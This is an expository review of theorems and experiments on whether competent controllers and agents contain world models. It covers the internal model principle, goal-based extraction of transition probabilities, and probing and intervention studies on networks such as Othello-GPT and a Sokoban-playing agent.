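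*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a critical post, argues that all these results follow almost trivially from the fact that probabilities summarize everything relevant in the data. It also points out that an agent with a fixed goal needs to know only how good each policy is, not what would happen if it followed that policy, which is why some learning programs do well without a model of their environment. A reply to the post, apparently by Wentworth, fully agrees about the original theorem and partly agrees about his own. But the two-round theorem does show that an agent needs to store more than decisions when it must prepare for many problems before it knows which one it will face.

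### The internal model principle

In 1976, Francis and Wonham published a more precise engineering result, the *internal model principle*. In its standard form, the principle is that a controller can cancel every disturbance of some kind exactly, and keep doing so when the equipment differs slightly from its design, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

Suppose a machine vibrates, and a controller pushes against the vibration. At each step t, the disturbance is d(t), the push is u(t), and the remaining error is e(t) = d(t) + u(t). The controller measures only the error. Suppose also that the vibration is a sine wave that repeats every six steps, with unknown size and timing. Every such wave satisfies

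d(t + 1) = d(t) − d(t − 1).

For example, a vibration might follow the wave 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and then repeat. To cancel it, the controller must push 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1. But once it succeeds, the error is zero, so the controller receives no more information about the vibration. If its push depended only on the current error, it would stop pushing and the vibration would return. The controller must therefore be able to produce the wave by itself.

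One controller that can do this is

u(t + 1) = u(t) − u(t − 1) − e(t) + e(t − 1).

The first two terms follow the same rule as the disturbance, and the last two correct the push when there is an error. If the controller starts from rest, it measures two errors and then cancels the vibration exactly. If its motor is weaker than the designer believed, so that each push has only 80 per cent of its intended effect, the error still approaches zero, falling on average to about 45 per cent of its previous size at each step. A controller that measured the vibration directly could push the opposite way without containing an oscillator, but with the weaker motor it would always leave a fifth of the vibration.

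For a constant disturbance, the controller needs an *integrator*, which adds up past errors and so keeps applying a correction after the error has disappeared. An ordinary on/off thermostat doesn't have one, but Ruffini (2025) points out in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that it is not a counterexample to the principle, because the room's temperature moves up and down within a band and never settles exactly at the chosen value.

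The classical proof assumes that the equipment and the source of the disturbance follow linear equations that don't change over time, and Ruffini notes that there is no equally general theorem for nonlinear systems. The proof in *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* also assumes that the equipment doesn't already generate signals of the relevant kind. Suppose a controller fills a water tank to a mark by opening the tap in proportion to how far the water is below it. The water will settle exactly at the mark even though the controller has no integrator, because the tank itself adds up the flow.

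Wonham later proved an abstract version that does not require linear equations, which the post *The Internal Model Principle* explains. It assumes that the combined state of a controller and its environment stays within a set of good states. It also assumes that, within this set, the controller's next state depends only on its current state, because it receives no error signal. Finally, it assumes that any two different good states sooner or later lead to different controller states. Two different good states therefore cannot have the same controller state now, because the controller would then go through the same sequence of states in both cases forever. So someone who knew how the system worked could follow the environment by watching only the controller.

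Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine these assumptions. They point out that many controllers never stop responding to their environment. For example, a controller that keeps a noisy system within a margin must react to the noise even while the system is in a good state. They also distinguish the source of the disturbances from the equipment under control. The theorem implies that the controller models the source alone only if each state of the source occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, an assumption they find hard to justify. Without it, the controller models the whole system, including itself.

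They also prove that one can interpret the controller's model as a set of beliefs that change over time in a consistent way but are unaffected by observations. In the vibration controller, for example, once the error is zero, the internal wave stays in step with the disturbance without further checks. This is a genuine model that predicts what will happen next, but only for waves of a single frequency.

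### Regulation as compression

Ruffini drops the requirement of exact regulation and counts a regulator as good if it makes the world's output simpler. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and let Δ be the reduction in K when someone switches the regulator on. Ruffini says that a regulator R contains a model of a world W if

M(W : R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

is positive, which means that a joint description of the two is shorter than two separate ones. Under a prior that favors short programs, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the observed output, is at most a constant times 2^(M − Δ). A pair with a large Δ and a small M is therefore very improbable. Unlike the internal model principle, this doesn't require linear equations or a copy of the disturbance, so Ruffini can count even an on/off thermostat as having a model.

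But Ruffini also infers that a small M is improbable overall, which does not follow, because there may be a huge number of pairs of world and regulator with a small M. Suppose a world prints a random string of n bits unless it receives a stop signal, and the regulator always sends one. The output becomes perfectly simple, so Δ is about n, but the regulator is too short to share more than a few bits with the world and does not contain a model of it. Each such world is very improbable, but there are 2ⁿ of them, one for each string, and their combined probability need not be small.

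### Control without models

Rodney Brooks built robots to show that useful behavior doesn't require a central model. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describes a robot called Allen with three layers of control. The first steers it away from nearby obstacles, the second makes it wander, and the third makes it head for distant places. Each layer connects sensing to movement without consulting a shared map. Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting soda cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam between its fingers, so it would grip a can that a person handed to it, without any record of where the can had come from. Brooks thought that a robot could use the world as its own model, because it could look again whenever it needed information.

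The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described even simpler machines in *Vehicles* (1984). One has a light sensor and a motorized wheel on each side, and each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp to the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle steers toward the lamp. If each sensor instead speeds up the wheel on its own side, the vehicle steers away. The two vehicles differ only in their wiring, though a spectator might say that the first hunts lamps and the second fears them.

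In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder discusses the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, and as it slows down, they drop and open the valve. A different device could measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate an adjustment. Van Gelder argues that Watt's governor does not perform these steps, even implicitly. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other, and he thinks it is a mistake to say that one represents the other. William Bechtel and others have replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it varies with the speed and the valve responds to it.

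Whichever side is right about representation, the governor has no model that predicts how the engine would respond to a different valve setting. Braitenberg's vehicles have no predictive model either. These examples refute Conant and Ashby's title if "model" has that narrower meaning, but they are compatible with the more careful theorems. The governor does not regulate exactly, because under a heavier load the valve has to stay further open, so the arms must stay lower and the engine runs slightly slower. Allen and Herbert could sense most of what they needed when they needed it, so they had little to remember. Toto, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, had to return to places it had visited, and it stored a map of landmarks.

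### Beliefs that an observer can ascribe

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that many successful agents appear to have no model. But they prove that every good regulator has one, in the sense that an observer can consistently interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The theorem applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and it doesn't require the agent to observe its environment fully.

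The observer first decides which combined states of agent and environment are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set*, a nonempty set of good combined states that the system never leaves once inside. When the agent is in internal state m, the observer ascribes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with m in the regulating set.

For example, suppose a room warms by 1°C a minute when the heating is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. A thermostat turns the heating on if it reads 19°C or less, turns it off if it reads 21°C or more, and otherwise leaves it alone. The goal is to keep the room between 18°C and 22°C. If the heating is on at 19°C, the room warms to 20°C and then 21°C, the heating turns off, and the room cools to 20°C and then 19°C. These four combined states form a regulating set in which the heating is on only at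 19°C or 20°C, and off only at 20°C or 21°C. The observer can therefore say that a thermostat with the heating on believes that the room is at 19°C or 20°C.

Virgo and colleagues require that an agent updating its beliefs never rule out a possibility that its earlier belief and new evidence leave open. The thermostat's beliefs meet this condition. If the room is at 19°C or 20°C and the heating runs for a minute, it will be at 20°C or 21°C. A reading of 21°C then rules out 20°C. The thermostat switches to its "off" state, in which it believes that the room is at 20°C or 21°C. This belief is true but less precise than the evidence allows, and the condition permits an agent to forget in this way.

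The general proof is short. If the environment is in a state the agent believes possible, the combined state is in the regulating set. The next combined state is then also in that set, so the environment's new state is one the agent's new belief allows. Because every state in the regulating set is good, the agent also believes that its goal is met.

This is close to the logicians' definition of knowledge. If the system starts in the regulating set and can start anywhere in it, the ascribed belief includes exactly the environment states that the agent's internal state does not rule out. The theorem then resembles Moses's principle about the conditions of actions. If the room must be within the target range whenever the thermostat is in a certain state, then a thermostat in that state knows, in this thin sense, that the room is within the range.

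The ascribed beliefs also depend on the observer's choices. The thermostat has a larger regulating set, in which the heating can be on anywhere from 18°C to 21°C and off anywhere from 19°C to 22°C. An observer who used this set would ascribe vaguer beliefs to the same device. Virgo and colleagues accept this, holding that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but that the interpretation belongs to the observer as much as to the agent.

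Some of these interpretations are trivial, as Virgo and colleagues illustrate with a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so the observer must always ascribe the same belief to it, namely that its environment is in one of the states in the regulating set. A detective eliminating suspects, by contrast, has beliefs that change with the evidence and guide what she does next. Braitenberg's vehicles and Brooks's robots lie between the two. The theorem therefore does not support Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should begin by building a model, and Virgo and colleagues do not think it does.

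It also makes "has a model" too weak to distinguish between successful regulators. A more informative measure is how much the ascribed belief varies with the agent's internal state. The belief ascribed to the doorstop doesn't vary at all, and the one ascribed to the thermostat varies only slightly. Even a belief that varies a lot need not contain a model of how the environment works. In the thermostat example, the observer supplied the fact that the room warms by 1°C a minute. Someone who took the thermostat apart could find the temperatures at which it switches, but not how fast the room warms.

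## Recovering a world model from what a competent agent does

A thermostat has only one goal, so its behavior reveals little about its environment, but an agent that can pursue many goals reveals much more. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that anyone who can see which action such an agent chooses for each goal can work out how its environment behaves, without looking inside the agent.

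### Goal depth and failure rate

Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. A *transition* is a combination of s, a and s′. There are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The corridor with two doors does not meet these conditions, because the agent cannot see which door leads out and the wrong door locks it in permanently.

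The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine these into a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

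The agent's policy involves no randomness, but it need not be optimal. It has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if its regret, as a fraction of the best achievable success probability, is at most δ for every goal of that depth or less. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

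Together the estimates predict the effects of every action in every state, so they form a world model in the narrow sense. The bound tightens as the agent fails less or handles deeper goals. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9) has the same bound as an optimal agent if it does so for goals about ten times as deep.

### Finding where the agent switches

Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door ten times, closing it whenever it opens. Each push has a 30 per cent chance of opening the door (P = 0.3). Before the first push, the robot raises one arm. It achieves its goal if it raises its left arm and the door opens at most k times, or if it raises its right arm and the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so an optimal robot raises the arm that goes with the more likely result.

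| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |

The robot switches at k = 3, and dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.3. This is exactly right partly by luck, because the robot would switch at 3 for any P between about 0.26 and 0.36. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median number of successes. The median never differs from the average by more than one, so the estimate improves as the number of tries grows.

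An imperfect agent may have to switch at the same place as a perfect one. If the robot raised its left arm at k = 2, it would succeed with probability 0.38 instead of 0.62, which is 38 per cent short of the best. A robot with a failure rate below 38 per cent must therefore still switch at k = 3. With a failure rate of 50 per cent, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

Each try involves two sub-goals, pushing the door and getting the required result. Raising an arm adds one more to the total, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. For P = 0.3 and an optimal agent, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.22 at depth 10, 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.065 at depth 100. These bounds are conservative because the proof uses an inequality that holds for any probability distribution.

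The theorem allows a capable agent to know very little about rare events. Suppose each push has a small chance of jamming the door for an hour. In 50 pushes, the door will probably never jam, whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in a hundred. An optimal robot makes the same choices in both cases, so its choices don't reveal which chance is correct. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited depth need not learn low-probability transitions. They also hope that people will use extracted models to check whether an agent's plans are safe, and rare accidents may matter most for that purpose.

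### Why immediate goals are not enough

At depth 1, n − 1 is zero and the bound is useless. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method would do better when the agent must achieve its goal at the next step. Suppose the robot can push or pull the door, and its goal is to have it open one step later. It only needs to know which action is more likely to work. It should push if pushing works 30 per cent of the time and pulling 10 per cent, and also if the figures are 90 and 80 per cent. Its choice to push shows at most that pushing works at least as often as pulling, which puts no limit on either probability.

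Richens and colleagues conclude that world models become necessary only when goals have several steps. This holds for the goals they consider, but the extra steps matter only because they give the agent something to compare P with. A lottery with known odds would also work. If the robot could either bet on a single push or enter a lottery that wins with probability λ, it would switch to the lottery when λ passed P. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a theorem about bets of this kind that applies even when the agent predicts only one step ahead.

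### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04.

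None of these agents met the theorem's conditions. At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked because the agents did well on average.

With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained for 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained for 10,000. Goals of depth 600 lowered these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited knowledge of the environment. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 steps give about 100 trials of each. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

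Each agent had learned an explicit model and used it to plan, but the extraction method had no access to this model. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behavior even when the theorem does not apply. Because every agent already had an explicit model, the experiment is not evidence that agents trained without one develop a model of their own.

### Predictive and causal models

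A table of transition probabilities predicts what follows from each of the agent's own actions, but it may not predict what happens when something else interferes with the environment. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that agents need a causal model to cope with such interference.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as how to classify an image, which does not affect the facts that determine whether it is right. The environment is a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An outside change can hold a variable at a fixed value or shift it by some amount, and the agent has a policy for each random mixture of such changes. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks in which the best policy depends on the environment, the optimal policies for all these mixtures determine the causal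 network and the probabilities of every variable that affects the agent's utility. One can recover the network by varying the mixture and finding the points at which the agent changes its decision.

If the agent gets slightly less expected utility than the best policy would, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the loss, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any such change.

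A causal model contains more than a predictive one. Suppose a door has a lamp above it. The lamp is lit half the time, the door is unlocked half the time, and when the lamp is lit, the door is unlocked with probability 0.8. The lock might control the lamp, or the lamp might control the lock, and an agent that only observes the lamp can make the same prediction in either case. Now suppose someone forces the lamp on. If the lock controls the lamp, the probability that the door is unlocked is 0.5. If the lamp controls the lock, it is 0.8. An agent that gains 1 by betting correctly that the door is unlocked, and loses 2 by betting wrongly, should bet only in the second case. To do well in both cases, it has to know whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp controls the lock.

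Richens and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If the state records both the lamp and the lock, and pressing a button resets them together, an agent can plan for any goal once it knows how often each combination follows a press. It doesn't need to know whether the lamp controls the lock or the lock controls the lamp, because the frequencies are the same either way.

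Nayebi points out that if choosing an action counts as intervening in the environment, a transition model gives the effects of those interventions, not just correlations. But it generally doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose a machine with two buttons, A and B, secretly tosses a fair coin. In one design, heads lights a lamp whichever button the agent presses. In another, heads lights the lamp if the agent presses A, and tails lights it if the agent presses B. Each button lights the lamp half the time in both designs. But if pressing A has just lit the lamp, pressing B instead would also have lit it in the first design and not in the second. The agent's chance of achieving any goal is the same in both designs, so it can be fully competent without knowing which one the machine has.

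### Agents that choose at random or fail at some goals

The original proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided their failure rate is below one half. For goals like the robot's, this limit is unavoidable, because the robot could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise. It would then succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible probability, and its choices would carry no information about the door. A robot that does not randomize must pick one of the two results. When the number of pushes is large, one result is almost certain for most values of k, so a robot that picks the other will almost always fail.

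Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals list each of the 1,024 possible orders of successes and failures in ten pushes as a separate sequence. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as one opening or several failures in a row. With P = 0.3, an optimal robot will bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.343) over one opening (0.3), but on one opening over four failures in a row (0.240). These two choices imply that P is between 0.276 and 0.318, a narrower range than the one from the robot's choices about ten pushes, although the goals have a depth of at most 9. For an agent that does not randomize and has a fixed failure rate between zero and one half, Cifuentes proves that the error falls at least as fast as (log n)/n.

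Nayebi replaces the worst-case requirement with one that the agent's average regret over a set of test goals be low, so the agent can fail badly at some of them. The agent may also choose at random. The set contains one goal for each transition and each value of k. The average error in the recovered probabilities is at most slightly more than the average regret, plus an amount that shrinks as the number of tries grows.

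This guarantee is informative only if average regret is well below one divided by the number of states. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so their average is 0.05. Someone who estimated every transition probability as zero, without consulting an agent, would have an average error of 0.05. An agent that knew nothing about the environment could also treat every transition as impossible and always bet on "at most k". Its average regret would be only about 0.05 when the number of tries was large, because it would be right about the many transitions that rarely or never happen.

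### When the agent cannot see the full state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent has to learn when it cannot fully observe its environment. Cifuentes and Nayebi have each proved theorems about this, but they consider different goals and reach conclusions about different kinds of knowledge.

Cifuentes keeps goals that refer to the real states, even if the agent cannot see them. Suppose the robot gets the same observation in every state. It can still pursue the goal of having the door open at most three times in ten pushes. After raising an arm, it moves at random. Because there is no deadline, it will eventually have pushed the door ten times without knowing it. No other way of moving gives a better chance of success, so the best first action still depends only on P. The choices of an agent with a failure rate below one half therefore determine the transition probabilities as accurately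 as they would if it could see everything.

This agent must have information about how the door works, but it doesn't need to know its own location or remember its past observations. Cifuentes finds the result somewhat counterintuitive and thinks it might fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long. It does fail if goals refer to observations instead of states, because a robot that always observes the same thing can then be optimal without any information about the door.

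Nayebi uses goals that do refer to observations. A *test* consists of a series of actions and a set of possible observations, such as opening the left door and seeing daylight. The agent bets at even odds on whether it will make one of those observations if it carries out the actions. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret rarely makes the wrong bet on tests where the probability of making one of those observations is far from one half.

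Such bets show which result the agent treats as more likely, but not how likely. An optimal agent makes the same bet whether a test succeeds 60 per cent of the time or 90 per cent, and Nayebi describes environments in which no set of even bets could distinguish the two. Lotteries solve this problem. If the agent chooses between each test and K lotteries with evenly spaced odds, the average squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 2r + 1/(4K²), where r is its average regret. With no regret and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05.

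Betting well in Nayebi's tests also requires memory. Suppose an agent in the corridor has listened once, with 85 per cent reliability, and the doors look the same whatever it heard. The test "open the left door and get out" succeeds with probability 0.85 if it heard "left" and 0.15 if it heard "right". An agent that remembers nothing of what it heard has to bet the same way in both cases. A wrong bet has a regret of 1 − 0.15/0.85, or 0.82, and a right bet has none, so the average regret over the two cases is 0.41. Betting at random gives the same average. Any agent that does better must have retained something that distinguishes the two cases.

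Wentworth's two-round theorem also showed that an agent must store whatever is relevant to its later decisions, but only if the agent performs perfectly. Nayebi's theorem instead quantifies how much performance an agent loses by forgetting such information. However, bets at even odds only require an agent to distinguish histories that call for opposite bets.

Under Cifuentes's theorem, the robot that always observes the same thing must have information about how often the door opens. Nayebi's tests require nothing of this robot, because it can predict its observations perfectly without knowing anything about the door. Nayebi's tests do require the agent that has listened in the corridor to remember what it heard, but for Cifuentes's goals it can move randomly after its first action. Nayebi's method can't generally recover the hidden transition probabilities, since different hidden mechanisms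 can produce the same observations. With further assumptions, it can recover the rules for updating the agent's predictions after each action and observation.

Nayebi draws some conclusions that go beyond the mathematics. If the agent faces several groups of tests, its memory must keep the distinctions that each group requires. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but the proof does not show that the agent keeps them in separate parts. If conditions change in ways that reverse the best bet, the agent must also keep track of which conditions hold. Nayebi compares such a record to the functional role of emotions. A program could meet this requirement with a single bit that records whether the signs are currently misleading, so the comparison adds little to the theorem.

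### A recoverable model and a model in use

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that general agents must have learned a world model. They also say it proves only that the policy encodes a model, not how the agent uses that model or what the agent knows.

The difference is easiest to see in an agent that consists of a table. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions. For goals with ten tries, k runs from 0 to 10, so the table needs 22,000 entries to specify the first action for every transition and every k. Another 400 entries can specify which way to go from each state to reach any other. With the right entries, this agent is optimal for all the goals that the proof uses, and we can recover an approximate model from its choices even though it never predicts anything. The agent could do nothing with a goal of a different kind, because the table would have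 no entry for it, but someone who decoded the table could plan for that goal.

Arguably, a truly general agent could not be a table. The number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that no physical memory could hold an entry for each. A compact agent would therefore have to work out its actions from something that many goals share, and a transition model is an obvious candidate. This is a good argument, but it depends on memory limits, which are not part of the theorem. The theorem requires competence at only a small set of goals, so it applies to more agents, including some for which a table is enough.

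The theorem better supports a claim about learning. Whoever filled in the table, or whatever process trained the agent, needed enough information about the environment to get the entries right. Richens and colleagues infer that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. If so, designers who avoid building an explicit model, as Brooks did, still need the information it would contain. It doesn't follow that the trained agent consults a model when it acts.

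We also have to know that the agent is competent before we can treat the recovered model as true. If the robot switches at k = 6, the door may open on 60 per cent of pushes, or the robot may be wrong about the door. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. The method can also miss what an agent knows if the agent has an excellent model but plans badly. To find out whether an agent uses a model, we have to examine its internal states or change them and see how its actions change.

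### How much competence the theorems assume

The goals in these proofs are unusual because success depends almost entirely on whether the robot knew the probability when it raised an arm. After that, it only has to keep trying. A critic could say the theorems merely show that agents who correctly answer questions about probabilities have information about those probabilities. A person might open stiff doors skillfully all her life and still be bad at choosing between "at most three in ten" and "more than three". Nayebi accepts that an agent need not make distinctions that its goals never test.

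More ordinary goals can also test such knowledge, though less precisely. The maintenance robot should attempt the repair itself only if it is more likely to succeed at that than at finding an engineer. Each such choice shows that one probability is at least roughly as high as another. An agent that chooses well among many varied alternatives must have information consistent with all these comparisons, but the comparisons may leave many individual probabilities uncertain. Everyday competence therefore requires a more or less complete model depending on how varied the agent's choices are.

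Using the method on a realistic environment would also take an enormous number of questions. If thirty yes-or-no features describe the state, there are more than a billion possible states and more than 10¹⁸ possible transitions for each action. Richens and colleagues say future work should look for methods that scale better.

The argument also assumes that the robot must raise an arm before it has pushed the door, so its policy must already contain information about the door. Many capable agents could instead gather this information first, like the doctor who tests for an allergy before she treats a patient. If the robot could push the door a hundred times before choosing an arm, it could start with no information about this door and still choose well. Its policy would need only a rule for counting openings and comparing the count with k. We could still recover P from its choices, but only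 because its history would now include the hundred pushes.

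## What trained networks represent and whether they act on it

A competent agent's choices can show that its policy contains information about its environment, but not whether the agent uses a model when it acts. If the agent is a neural network, researchers can also look inside it. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small program, to predict a fact from the activations alone. An *intervention* changes some activations to roughly what they would be if the fact were different, while the input stays the same. If the network then acts as though the world had changed, it uses those activations.

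The two tests can give different results. Someone could train a probe to work out the shape of the track from the hard drive of the go-kart that saved all its sensor readings, but altering the data on the drive would not change how the go-kart steers.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both tests to a network called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move can flip the opponent's discs to the player's own color. The network learned only from lists of moves, yet it could continue a game with legal moves.

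The network might have done this by picking up patterns in the lists, but probes could recover the current position from its activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to finding two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that exactly matches the board of a game you are playing. You would conclude that whoever arranged the seeds is keeping track of the game and using them to choose moves. To check that the seeds affect the moves, you would have to rearrange some and see whether the moves changed. Li and colleagues did the equivalent by editing the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit it, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains.

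In these experiments, linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, did worse than more complex ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. To tell whether a disc is black, a probe must check whose disc it is against whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. Linear probes worked when they were trained to predict whose disc it was, and Nanda and colleagues could control the network's moves by adding simple patterns to its activations. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the fact in the wrong form.

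In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

### Plans in an agent trained without a model

Othello-GPT only predicts moves, so it has no goal to plan for. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is *model-free*, which means its designers gave it no explicit world model to plan with. It learned by trial and error over 250 million moves.

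For each square, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Other probes predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto the square. The board doesn't show these facts, because they depend on what the agent will do. Since a likely route might still be predictable from the board alone, Bush and colleagues also trained similar probes on the board itself, and these did far worse.

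The decoded predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when one turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves before playing.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short path, which it normally took, or a long one. They added the pattern for "never steps here" to the activations for squares on the short path, and the pattern for the direction it would need to move at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long path and solved the level 90 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30 per cent when they added random patterns of similar size. Similar edits made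 it push a box along a longer route 56 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The interventions are good evidence that the agent's plans influence its actions. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, since it consists mostly of examples in which a decoded route improves. The probes show what the agent predicts will happen if it follows its own plan, which is less than a world model covering every possible action. Still, the agent does predict some effects of its actions, even though nobody built a model into it.

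### A bad map or a lost driver

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether networks that give good directions have a coherent map. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on routes between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each route had an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "southeast". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the length of each street, and another from random walks. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of trips it had not seen. Its next direction was almost always legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection in 91 per cent of cases.

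Vafa and colleagues show why legal moves are weak evidence, using a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

A stricter test, called *compression*, compares two trips that reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same final destination. Any directions that are legal after one route are legal after the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50, where 1 is a perfect score.

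Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. Some of the streets on this map ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers. Random errors alone don't explain this, because correct directions with random errors added at the same rate produced a much better map.

The problem hurt performance when Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing some of the directions with other legal ones. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent when they replaced 1 per cent of the directions, and to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent.

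In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) have since examined the internal activations of these networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They found a distinct pattern of activations for almost every intersection. To test whether the network used these patterns, they placed the taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the pattern for its actual intersection, and added the pattern for an intersection on another side of the destination. The network chose the move that would have been right from the new intersection in 93 per cent of 200 such cases. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it 8 per cent of the time when they used the patterns for random intersections instead.

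The network also represents which streets connect the intersections, so it has a faithful map. Its mistakes come mainly from losing track of the taxi's location. The patterns for different intersections overlap, and when the taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination, the signal for its current intersection becomes weak. The pattern for another intersection can then outweigh it, and the network outputs a direction that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location.

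When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, success on their detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, but many failures remained.

The table combines results from both papers. The detour results are for random detours.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
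| Streets recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Compression score (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with half the directions replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

The newer work overturns the claim that the random-walk network's map is incoherent. That network accurately represents how its environment works but sometimes misrepresents its current state. The claim still seems right for the other two networks. Their maps are weak, although both networks represent the direction of the destination and use it to steer.

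A driver who sees only the best routes has little need to learn the nearby streets. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did badly.

### Orbits without forces

A network can also predict its environment accurately using a different model from the one researchers hoped to find. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that accurately predicted the positions of planets, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a few examples in which the correct output was the gravitational force on the planet. These should have been enough if the network was already using Newton's laws, but it predicted the forces badly. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed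 depending on which part of the data the researchers used.

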